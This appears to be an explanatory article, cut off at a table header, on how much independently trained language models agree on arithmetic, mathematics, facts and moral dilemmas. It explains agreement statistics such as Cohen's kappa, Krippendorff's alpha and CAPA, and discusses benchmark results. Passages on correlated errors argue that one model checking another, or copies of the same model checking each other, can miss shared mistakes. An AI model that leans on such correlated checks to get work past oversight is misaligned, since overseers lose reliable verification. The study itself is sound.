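# Do independently trained language models agree more on mathematics and facts than on moral judgments?

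## What does it mean for independently trained models to agree, and how is agreement measured?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Several companies build such models separately, including OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). These models often give matching answers to the same question. They agree on 17 × 24 and on the capital of Australia. Fairly often they also agree on who behaved badly in a family quarrel, which can't be settled by calculating or looking up the answer.

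Engineers have a practical reason to ask whether models agree more on mathematics and facts than on morals, and if so, why. They increasingly use one model to check another's work, treating agreement as a sign of correctness. But two models can also agree because both have made the same mistake, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Philosophers have an older reason to ask. When people from separate traditions arrive at the same moral view, some philosophers count this as evidence that moral truth exists. The same argument could be made about models, but its strength depends on how independent the models are and on what counts as agreement.

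### From text to assistant

Training begins with a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from a very large corpus, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

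Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it example answers and reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. They also reward it for correct answers in fields where a computer can check them, such as mathematics and programming. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the parameters the previous phase produced. Post-training often uses orders of magnitude less data than pretraining, and some developers add a phase between the two with a higher proportion of code and mathematics. Anthropic (2026) says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and varied datasets, then did "substantial post-training" to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

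A model can therefore learn its moral answers and its arithmetic answers in different ways. Multiplication has a checkable result, so every developer who rewards correct multiplication trains models towards the same answers. A verdict on euthanasia can't be checked by a program, and a model's answer is instead shaped by the pretraining text, the preferences of human raters, and the company's view of how its assistant should behave.

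A model family is the set of models that one developer builds from a common line of training. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku form one family, and the GPT models form another. Models in the same family can be expected to agree, so the interesting comparisons are between families. Even models from different companies may not be independent, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. One of Google's models and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

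### Separate developers, overlapping text

"Independently trained" means that separate developers trained the models with separate pipelines, though not necessarily on separate text. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, with Wikipedia and the blogging site Blogspot among its most frequent domains. The archive excludes pages behind a login, which leaves out much of social media. Developers filter this text in their own ways and add other sources, such as scientific papers and encyclopedias, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

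European rules now oblige developers to publish summaries of their training data, and these confirm that competing developers use some of the same sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's matching document for GPT-6 Astra both name Common Crawl. Nobody outside the companies can work out how large the overlap is. Anthropic's summary gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top band on the form, and describes the websites the company crawled in phrases like "math sites". Other models may have no summary. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a register from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists models that need one but for which the lab could not find any, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models, but most of their developers do not publish the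 training data.

Text can also pass from model to model. Anthropic's summary reports training on synthetic data written by language models, including some of Anthropic's own unreleased models. If one developer trains a model on text from another developer's model, the new model can learn the other's answers even if the two corpora share no human-written pages. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and GPT and Claude are only partly independent because their developers differ but some of their source text is the same. Experiments are needed to determine whether the shared text explains the shared answers.

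### Fact against morals, settled against contested

People can answer mathematical questions by calculation or proof, and questions of empirical fact by observing the world. Moral judgments concern what someone ought to do or who is to blame.

There is a second distinction, and it is easy to mistake for the first. A settled question is one on which informed people nearly all give the same answer. On a contested question they divide. Both sorts turn up in every domain:

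| | Settled | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | What is 17 × 24? | Does the continuum hypothesis have a definite truth value? |
| Empirical fact | What is the capital of Australia? | How many jobs does a higher minimum wage cost? |
| Moral judgment | May you torture a child for fun? | May a doctor help a dying patient to die? |

Researchers rarely fill the table evenly. Tests of arithmetic and general knowledge need an answer key, so they use settled questions. Moral datasets lean towards dilemmas, because a dataset of questions like the one about torture would be uninteresting. Comparing the usual arithmetic test with the usual moral one therefore changes both the subject and how settled the questions are. If models agree on 95% of the sums and 70% of the dilemmas, the gap could reflect a difference between mathematics and morals. It could equally reflect a difference between settled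 and unsettled questions, in which case models would also disagree about the minimum wage and agree about torture.

"Settled" means that nearly all informed people agree, and they can still be wrong, as they have been before. It is also harder to say who counts as informed in the bottom row than in the other two. An economist has some claim to be better informed about the minimum wage than a passer-by, but people dispute who has that standing on euthanasia. In practice, a researcher has to use something like a survey and call a moral question settled when nearly everyone answers it the same way.

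### Counting matches

The simplest measure is raw agreement:

A = (questions on which both models give the same answer) ÷ (all questions)

Agreement, as measured here, depends only on the models' answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) calls this functional similarity and distinguishes it from similarity in the models' internal activity. Two models can reach the same answer by different internal routes. Comparing answers also works on models whose internals only the developer can see, which is a large practical advantage.

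Raw agreement has a peculiarity that matters a great deal for comparing domains. Suppose every question has k options, one of them right. Model 1 is right with probability a₁ and model 2 with probability a₂. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that a model that errs picks among the k − 1 wrong options at random. The two match if both are right, which has probability a₁a₂. They also match if both are wrong, with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and happen to land on the same wrong option, a chance of 1 in k − 1. Adding these gives

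A = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

With four options, two models at 95% accuracy agree on 0.9025 + 0.0008, or about 90% of questions, and two models at 60% agree on 0.36 + 0.053, or about 41%. The models in each pair make errors independently, so the whole 49-point gap comes from accuracy. If the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, their wrong answers rarely match, so the second term nearly disappears and agreement is close to a₁a₂.

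Whether raw agreement is a good measure depends on the question. We can use it to test whether models agree more on arithmetic than on something else, and "because they usually get arithmetic right" is a good explanation if they do. But raw agreement doesn't measure whether models resemble each other more than their accuracy alone would require. It is easy to confuse these two questions, usually by quoting a high agreement figure from an easy test as though it showed that all models think alike.

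### Correcting for answer frequencies

Accuracy is one way to get matches cheaply. Another is to give the same answer to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for pairs of human raters, corrects for this second way:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each model kept its overall answer frequencies but assigned its answers to questions at random. Pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two models' frequencies for each possible answer and adding the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less than that.

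Suppose two models give matching answers to 90 of 100 yes/no questions. If each model answers "yes" to 50 questions, Pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. If each instead answers "yes" to 95, still with 90 matches, Pₑ rises to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05. In this second case, each model answers "no" to five questions, but the two never answer "no" to the same question, so all 90 matches are "yes" answers.

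Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of the 60 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half the dogs passed, with the same 53 matches, kappa was 0.77. They also call the usual verbal labels for kappa ("slight", "excellent") somewhat arbitrary and suggest reporting agreement on each answer separately. In the original data, agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

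Kappa can be misleadingly low on settled moral questions. If two models are asked whether each of 100 atrocities is permissible, they might both answer "no" to nearly all of them and agree on 98, yet kappa may well be near zero. Kappa is low because nearly all the answers are the same, not because the models lack a common view of atrocities. Adding plainly innocent acts to the list would test whether the models distinguish permissible acts from impermissible ones. A low kappa on moral questions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the balance of answers.

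The choice of measure can change which pair of models appears more alike. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), several models rated how well the parts of machine-written survey summaries fitted together, using a three-point scale. Amazon's Titan Express and Meta's Llama 3.3 matched on 84% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.44. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro matched on slightly fewer, 82%, but had a higher kappa of 0.56.

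For more than two models the usual choice is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items 0 or 1. They differ on four items, so Dₒ is 0.4. Their twenty marks include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two marks drawn at random differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6)/(20 × 19), or 0.442, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095. Although Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items, their agreement is only slightly better than chance.

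Alpha suits language models because it tolerates missing data, such as when a model refuses some questions, and can account for how far apart two ratings are. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, for example, a 6 against a 7 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. But alpha depends on whether near misses get partial credit, so values from different studies may not be comparable. Using the same ratings from Titan Express and Llama 3.3, Bedemariam and colleagues got an alpha of 0.68 with partial credit for near misses and 0.43 when only exact matches counted.

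Neither coefficient removes the effect of accuracy, although people often take the phrase "chance-corrected agreement" to mean that it does. The correct answers on a multiple-choice test are spread across the four letters, so the models use each letter about equally often and Pₑ is 0.25. For the two imaginary pairs described earlier, kappa is 0.87 when the models are 95% accurate and 0.22 when they are 60% accurate, even though the errors in both pairs are independent by construction. Goel and colleagues object to kappa on these grounds. They add that the letters are arbitrary labels that a test-setter could shuffle, so the frequencies that kappa corrects for do not mean much.

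### Counting shared mistakes

A more direct way to take accuracy out is to ignore every question that either model gets right. Error agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

E = (questions on which both give the same wrong answer) ÷ (questions on which both are wrong)

Kim and colleagues use this measure for their multiple-choice data because two accurate models will match on many questions simply because both are right. The chance level depends on the number of options. With four options, three are wrong, so two models that err at random will choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. On another of their question sets, where most questions had ten options, random errors would coincide 12.7% of the time. An error agreement of 0.40 would therefore be close to chance on a four-option test but about three times chance on the ten-option set.

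Error agreement above chance does not by itself show that two models had common training. Wrong options are seldom equally tempting, because a good test-writer includes the answer that a careless person would give, and two models with nothing in common might both choose it. Error agreement also becomes harder to measure as models improve, because they miss fewer of the same questions. Two models at 95% accuracy with independent errors will both be wrong on two or three questions in a thousand, which is too few to learn much from. A study of shared errors in arithmetic therefore needs problems hard enough that models often get them wrong.

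Gorbett and colleagues connect error rates and shared errors in one formula. They consider false claims that two models might wrongly accept. If the models' error rates on those claims are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

F = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected if the two models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from failing on the same claims. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would overlap on 0.5% of claims. The overlap could reach 5% if the weaker model also failed on every claim the better model got wrong. Since the overlap can be ten times larger at the same error rates, accuracy figures alone cannot show how much two models' errors overlap.

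Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, which Goel and colleagues devised, keeps all the questions and the general form of kappa but changes what counts as chance. It also uses the probabilities that a model attaches to the options, where these are available. Write p₁(o) for the probability that model 1 gives to option o, and p̄₁ for the average probability that it gives to the correct option. Then

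Cₒ = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁(o) · p₂(o)

Cₑ = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average over questions of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (Cₒ − Cₑ)/(1 − Cₑ)

Cₒ is the chance that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Using probabilities avoids some odd results of counting matching top answers. If one model splits 49 to 51 between two options and another splits 51 to 49, the count scores them 0 because their top answers differ, though the models are nearly identical. It scores 1 for a model at 99 to 1 and a model at 51 to 49, which have the same top answer but quite different confidence. Cₒ is about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second.

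Cₑ is the accuracy formula from earlier, with average probabilities in place of accuracies. When probabilities are unavailable, Goel and colleagues assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest. With these values, both imaginary pairs, at 95% and at 60%, have a CAPA of zero. A positive CAPA means that the models agree more than independent models with the same accuracies would.

The formula for agreement between independent models, however, assumes that every question is equally hard. For example, two models might each score 75% on four-option questions because both always get the easy half right and each answers half of the hard ones correctly, independently of the other. They would agree on all the easy questions and a third of the hard ones, or 67% overall, while the formula gives 58%. CAPA would be 0.20, only because the same questions are hard for both models.

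### The missing answer key

Error agreement and CAPA both require someone to say which answers are right. This is possible for arithmetic and settled facts, and roughly possible for settled moral questions, because nearly everyone would mark the answers the same way. Contested moral questions have no agreed answers, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) describes "correctness" as undefined in normative judgment. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* explains the distinction medical statisticians make between validity, which is agreement with a gold standard, and reliability, which is agreement between raters who have no such standard and is therefore the only one of the two that can be measured on contested moral questions.

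When a question has no answer key, researchers can try using human opinion instead. Kim and colleagues did something like this when they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They hand-labelled some of the pairs, treated those ratings as the truth, and checked whether the models departed from them in the same direction, though they noted that such evaluations are subjective. This approach is tolerable for résumés but works less well for a moral question such as euthanasia. If people divide 55 to 45, a model is marked wrong whenever it sides with the minority, and two models that both do so appear to share a mistake. Their shared departure from the majority is worth knowing about, but it is different from giving the same wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

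Shared errors can sometimes be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models both a claim and its complement, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. For example, if two models jointly accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also accept the true one, the check detects those 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both models accept only the false claim, which the check can't distinguish from agreement on the truth. One could try the same check with "assisted dying is permissible" and "assisted dying is impermissible", but it assumes that exactly one claim in each pair is true, which some philosophers deny about morals. Even if that assumption holds, the check would still miss moral errors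 that both models make consistently.

So any comparison that includes contested moral questions must use raw agreement, kappa or alpha, and these depend heavily on how the researcher set up the test.

### Which questions, in what form, how many times

The first step in measuring agreement is choosing the questions, and this choice can change the result. If models agree on 98% of settled moral questions and 60% of contested ones, a questionnaire with four settled questions for each contested one will show about 90% agreement on morals. With the proportions reversed, it will show about 68%. Both figures would be accurate, but neither would be the overall level of moral agreement, because there is no natural population of moral questions, or of arithmetic problems, to sample from.

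The format of the question matters nearly as much. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models choose among five verdicts for each post. The models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) are all now well over a year old. When the researchers removed the list of verdicts for a smaller sample, 55% of the verdicts changed, and in 21% of cases the models gave no verdict. Part of that 55% is noise, because another model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts, and two people who did the same sorting matched only 66% of the time. Still, a forced choice produces verdicts that the models would not otherwise have given, and it can also produce agreement. Gorbett and colleagues found a systematic lean towards "yes" in the open-weight models they tested, and two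 models with that lean will match on many yes/no questions even where they have no common view. Arithmetic is less affected, because a sum has a definite answer whether or not the options are listed.

Last, a model does not always agree with itself. Within-model consistency is how often a model repeats its answer when someone asks again or rewords the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered post three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range for repetition alone (4% to 13%, depending on the model). Retelling the quarrel from another point of view changed 24.3%, clearly more than repetition can explain.

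Inconsistency of this kind limits how often models can agree with each other. If two models draw their answers at random from their own probabilities, their rate of agreement cannot exceed the geometric mean of the rates at which each agrees with itself (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The maximum possible agreement on a moral dataset is therefore somewhat below 100%, and it may be lower than the maximum for arithmetic. For the Reddit posts, the correction is small. If nearly all the inconsistent cases split two to one, two runs of DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four models, match about 91% of the time, and the maximum for every pair of models is above 90%. The pairs agreed on between 63% and 77% of posts, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.62, so random variation within each model cannot account for most of the disagreement.

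## How much do models agree on arithmetic and mathematics?

Current models agree on almost all school mathematics, mainly because they get almost all of it right. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave seven standard tests, five of them mathematical, to four models from separate developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. GSM8K consists of word problems for schoolchildren and is the closest to plain arithmetic. MATH-500 and the two AIME papers come from high-school competitions, and OlympiadBench comes from mathematical olympiads. The other two tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, with ten options per question), provide a comparison.

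| Test | Qwen3-235B correct | DeepSeek-V3.2 correct | All four models gave the same answer | All four gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.1% | 53.4% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 28.8% | 13.1% | 3.0% |
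| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 42.5% | 48.0% | 14.3% |

The two accuracy columns score each model's majority answer over repeated attempts. For the last two columns, each of the four models answered once.

These scores are some way below the best of 2026. When Liu replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the panel's most common answer was right on 90% of AIME 2024, up from 70%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the panel gained six.

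### The agreement that accuracy brings

On GSM8K, high accuracy leaves little room for disagreement. If one model is wrong on 3.3% of the problems and another on 2.8%, both are right on at least 93.9%. Unlike the earlier formula for expected agreement, this minimum doesn't assume that the errors are independent. On AIME 2025, where the two models score 33% and 53%, the minimum is zero. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 18% of problems.

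Liu also ran two of the open-weight models as a pair. They gave the same answer on about 97% of GSM8K, 89% of MATH-500, 40% of AIME 2024 and 37% of AIME 2025. All of these questions have settled answers, but the models agreed less as the problems got harder. Any comparison between mathematics and morals therefore depends on how hard the mathematics is, as well as how contested the moral questions are. Models will probably agree more on GSM8K than on moral questions, but they could easily agree less on AIME 2025 than on a set of moral dilemmas.

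Open research problems are harder still. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which its AI solved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that this was under 10% of the problems OpenAI had tried. If two models each solved a tenth of the problems independently, both would solve only one problem in a hundred. The real overlap would probably be larger, since some open problems are easier than others. On these problems, "disagreement" usually means that one model has a proof and the other has nothing, rather than that they give opposite answers.

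### When models are wrong

Liu treats shared mistakes with a small mathematical model that has three inputs:

- a, the models' mean accuracy
- ρ, the correlation between two models' errors, which is high if they tend to fail on the same problems
- s, the chance that a model that errs gives the one wrong answer that other erring models also tend to give

Each problem has its own probability p that a model will solve it. The values of p follow a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1, with mean a and a spread chosen to produce the correlation ρ. Given p, each model succeeds or fails independently. A model that fails gives the common wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer of its own. Letting p vary accounts for differences in difficulty between problems, which CAPA does not do.

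The chance that all M models give the same wrong answer is then

F = sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

where E[(1 − p)ᴹ], the chance that all M are wrong, is the product of ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j) for j = 0, 1, …, M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1. Liu calls F the shared-error floor, because nobody can detect these errors by looking for disagreement. Some problems have several tempting wrong answers. For those, sᴹ becomes s₁ᴹ + s₂ᴹ + …, with one share for each. The change matters most on MMLU-Pro, where the single-answer version predicted a floor of 41%, the version with several shares predicted 15.5%, and the measured value was 14.3%.

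MATH-500 makes a convenient worked example. The measured correlation across families is 0.47, and erring models' answers divide among the leading wrong answers in shares of 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04. Assume a mean accuracy of 93%, which is close to the scores of single models on this test. Then k = 1/0.47 − 1 = 1.13, and the chance that all four models are wrong is

0.07 × 0.507 × 0.665 × 0.746 = 0.0176

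The first model fails on 7% of problems. When it fails, the second also fails 51% of the time. When both fail, the third fails 66% of the time, and when all three fail, the fourth fails 75% of the time. All four therefore fail on 1.76% of problems, or about one in 57. If the errors were independent and each model failed 7% of the time, all four would fail on only about one in 40,000. When all four fail, the chance that they give the same wrong answer is 0.78⁴ + 0.18⁴ + 0.04⁴ = 0.371, so F is 0.0176 × 0.371, or about 0.65%. That is about three problems in 500, compared with the two on which Liu's panel actually shared a wrong answer.

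The same correlation also makes the models share more right answers. With these inputs, all four would be right on 86% of problems, compared with 75% if their errors were independent, and the measured figure is just under 85%. Most of the unanimity on MATH-500 therefore comes from high accuracy, and a smaller part comes from the models tending to solve the same problems.

It is less clear what the correlation shows about training. Liu reports an average ρ of 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between families, and treats this ordering as evidence that separately trained models err more independently. Repeated samples had the highest correlation on all five tests for which Liu gives values, but the difference between the other two groups was inconsistent. Correlation between families was lower than within the Qwen family on MATH-500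 and AIME 2024, but higher on GSM8K, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Also, in Liu's statistical model the correlation comes entirely from some problems being harder than others, so models with no training text in common could still have a correlation of 0.47.

A shared wrong answer is a better sign of a shared misconception. Liu concludes that these are noticeable in science and nearly absent in mathematics, but the claim about mathematics is too strong. It holds for AIME and MATH-500 but not for OlympiadBench. When the panel was unanimous, it was correct every time on AIME, though on only 16 problems, and 99.5% of the time on MATH-500. On OlympiadBench, all four models gave the same wrong answer on 4.0% of problems (about 27 of 674), a higher rate than on GPQA. Unanimous answers were still correct more often on OlympiadBench (92.5%) than on GPQA (76.9%), because the models were unanimous far more often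 on OlympiadBench.

Some of these may be grading errors. Liu inspected all six GPQA questions that the whole panel got wrong. In two, the models' answer was correct but the grading program rejected its form. In a third, the models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole and the answer key had 11.44 kJ per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. The other three look like real mistakes. In one, about a particle accelerator, every model counted 2,500 revolutions, but the key had 3,536. The numbers differ by a factor of √2, and four models would be unlikely to reach the same wrong number through careless slips, so they probably all set the problem up in the same mistaken way. If the olympiad errors are of this kind, they come from applying a standard method where it doesn't fit. The models could have learned the method from the same textbooks or picked it up separately because it usually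 works.

### How models represent numbers

Similar internal machinery for numbers might explain why models share both right and wrong answers, and researchers have found a similarity of this kind. A model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. Llama 3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so one can line up the thousand embeddings in order and see how they change. They change in waves, and a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of the wave at each period, has sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 follows the last digit.

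*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found these peaks in every pretrained system it examined. Some were transformers, the usual design for language models, including GPT-2, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Llama 3 and 4, and DeepSeek-V3. Others had different designs, such as Mamba and Kimi-Linear. The peaks also appeared in GloVe and FastText, older methods that only assign lists of numbers to words. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings, which was not true of the embeddings of randomly chosen word pieces. The distances between number embeddings also matched well across models, though less well for some of the Phi models.

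Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so the peaks alone don't show that all these systems have learned the same arithmetic. The peaks in the text presumably reflect people's fondness for round numbers.

They therefore also tested whether a model's number embeddings are usable. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a number's remainder on division by T from its embedding, and scored it with Cohen's kappa, written here as a percentage. For T = 10, where the remainder is the last digit, the probe scored 85 on a transformer and 78 on Gated DeltaNet, another architecture. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had an even stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer when trained on the same text, but its probe did no better than chance.

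A simple example shows how this can happen. Each number is written as n = 10m + r, where r is its last digit, and its embedding is A·r + B·m. The strength of the peak depends on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, which depends only on A. Whether a probe can separate the digits also depends on how widely the numbers with the same last digit are scattered, which depends on B. When B is small, the numbers ending in 7 form a tight cluster. Making B large spreads them among the numbers ending in 6 and 8 without weakening the peak. Fu and colleagues proved that, in general, a linear probe can't work without a peak, but a peak of any strength doesn't guarantee that the probe will work.

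They then varied the ingredients of training one at a time, using models of about 300 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of text.

Replacing every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency preserved the peaks but reduced the probe's performance to chance. Moving runs of numbers between passages, so that they no longer matched the surrounding words, lowered the last-digit score from 85 to 29. Allowing only one number in each passage gave a score of 45. Models therefore seem to learn usable number codes partly from nearby words and partly from other numbers.

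Two designs besides the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, also learned usable codes. The LSTM did so only with residual connections, which let information skip past a layer. The effect of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, differed by architecture. Muon scored higher than AdamW for the transformer (85 against 72) but lower for Mamba-2 (77 against 80).

**Task and tokenizer.** The researchers also trained transformers from scratch only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into blocks of three digits, and the model has to add block by block. To add 417,905 and 230,348, it computes 905 + 348 = 1,253, writes 253 and carries the 1. Each block's sum therefore wraps round at 1,000. Both optimizers led to nearly perfect probe scores on this task. With numbers of up to three digits and sums no greater than 999, each number fits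 in one token and no sum wraps round. The codes then varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and probe scores stayed near chance.

Changing the number base changed the code as well. Models that learned addition in base 10 had usable codes for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, and those that learned in base 15 had them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 the probes stayed at chance. The periods thus follow from how people write numbers, and a civilization that counted in fifteens would presumably train models with different waves. This is some evidence against reading the shared code as a discovery about numbers themselves. (Whether models' internal representations converge in general is a larger question, taken up later.)

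Pretrained models of 124 million to 671 billion parameters had nearly perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10, so the LSTM's failure doesn't carry over to today's chatbots. But current models may differ in how they use the code. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in a model's internal activity that control its answer to a sum. Copying the activity along those directions from another sum changes the answer to that of the other sum. The most wave-like of these directions accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama3.1-8B and 23% in Google's Gemma4-12B. Štefánik and colleagues could not have found a difference like this by comparing distances, because they did not intervene on the models' answers.

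The shared code explains little about why models agree on arithmetic. A spreadsheet stores numbers in binary rather than as waves, yet it gives the same answer to 17 × 24 as every competent language model. Similar internals might matter more for shared mistakes, but none of these experiments tested whether two models with similar number codes make the same errors.

### Two refutations of one hypothesis

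In October 2026, models from two companies reached the same result on a famous open problem. The problem concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some assignment of values to n true-or-false variables makes every clause of a logical formula true, where each clause has three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Refuting it requires an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

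According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT on October 16, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The file name of OpenAI's paper includes the date October 25, and the company announced the result on October 26. According to Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Anthropic released its paper after OpenAI's announcement.

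Anthropic describes the two results as independent and concurrent. If its date is right, Claude had the core algorithm nine days before the date on OpenAI's paper, so it can't have copied the published proof. That would make the results fairly strongly independent, but the evidence is the company's own account. The two models also had a good deal in common. Both could draw on decades of published work on satisfiability (Anthropic's paper has 92 references), and OpenAI had released its 722 manuscripts ten days before Claude's discovery. Companies announce the problems their models solve, so one famous problem that both models solved doesn't show how often their successes coincide.

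Both companies had their proofs checked with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, explains that someone still has to translate the theorem into Lean, and a faulty translation can leave Lean verifying the wrong theorem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the translation for OpenAI's proof and found it correct. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper does, but one still low enough to refute the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof, and that other instances of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed version.

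Liu's correlations show that repeated samples of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so a copy of Claude is a weaker check on Claude than a different model would be. Lean's verification doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. People have also worked through the result. Computational Complexity reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and that OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that followed a month later.

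The hypothesis is false, and nobody can validly prove a false statement, so any two models that settled the question correctly had to agree. Similar methods would be more surprising than the same verdict, since a theorem can have many proofs. The two algorithms show a small hint of similarity, because both count all the assignments that satisfy a formula, although refuting the hypothesis only required deciding whether one exists.

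## How much do models agree on questions of fact?

A model can calculate 17 × 24, but it has to learn the capital of Australia from text or look it up. On exam questions, models agree more than one might expect if they shared only the facts that the web repeats often, because models that miss the same question often give the same wrong answer. They agree less on claims that people send to fact-checkers, where five leading models were unanimous little more than a third of the time.

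### Shared errors on exam questions

In 2025 Kim and colleagues collected the answers of more than 350 models from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Both use multiple-choice exam questions. HELM's have four options each, and most of Hugging Face's have ten.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
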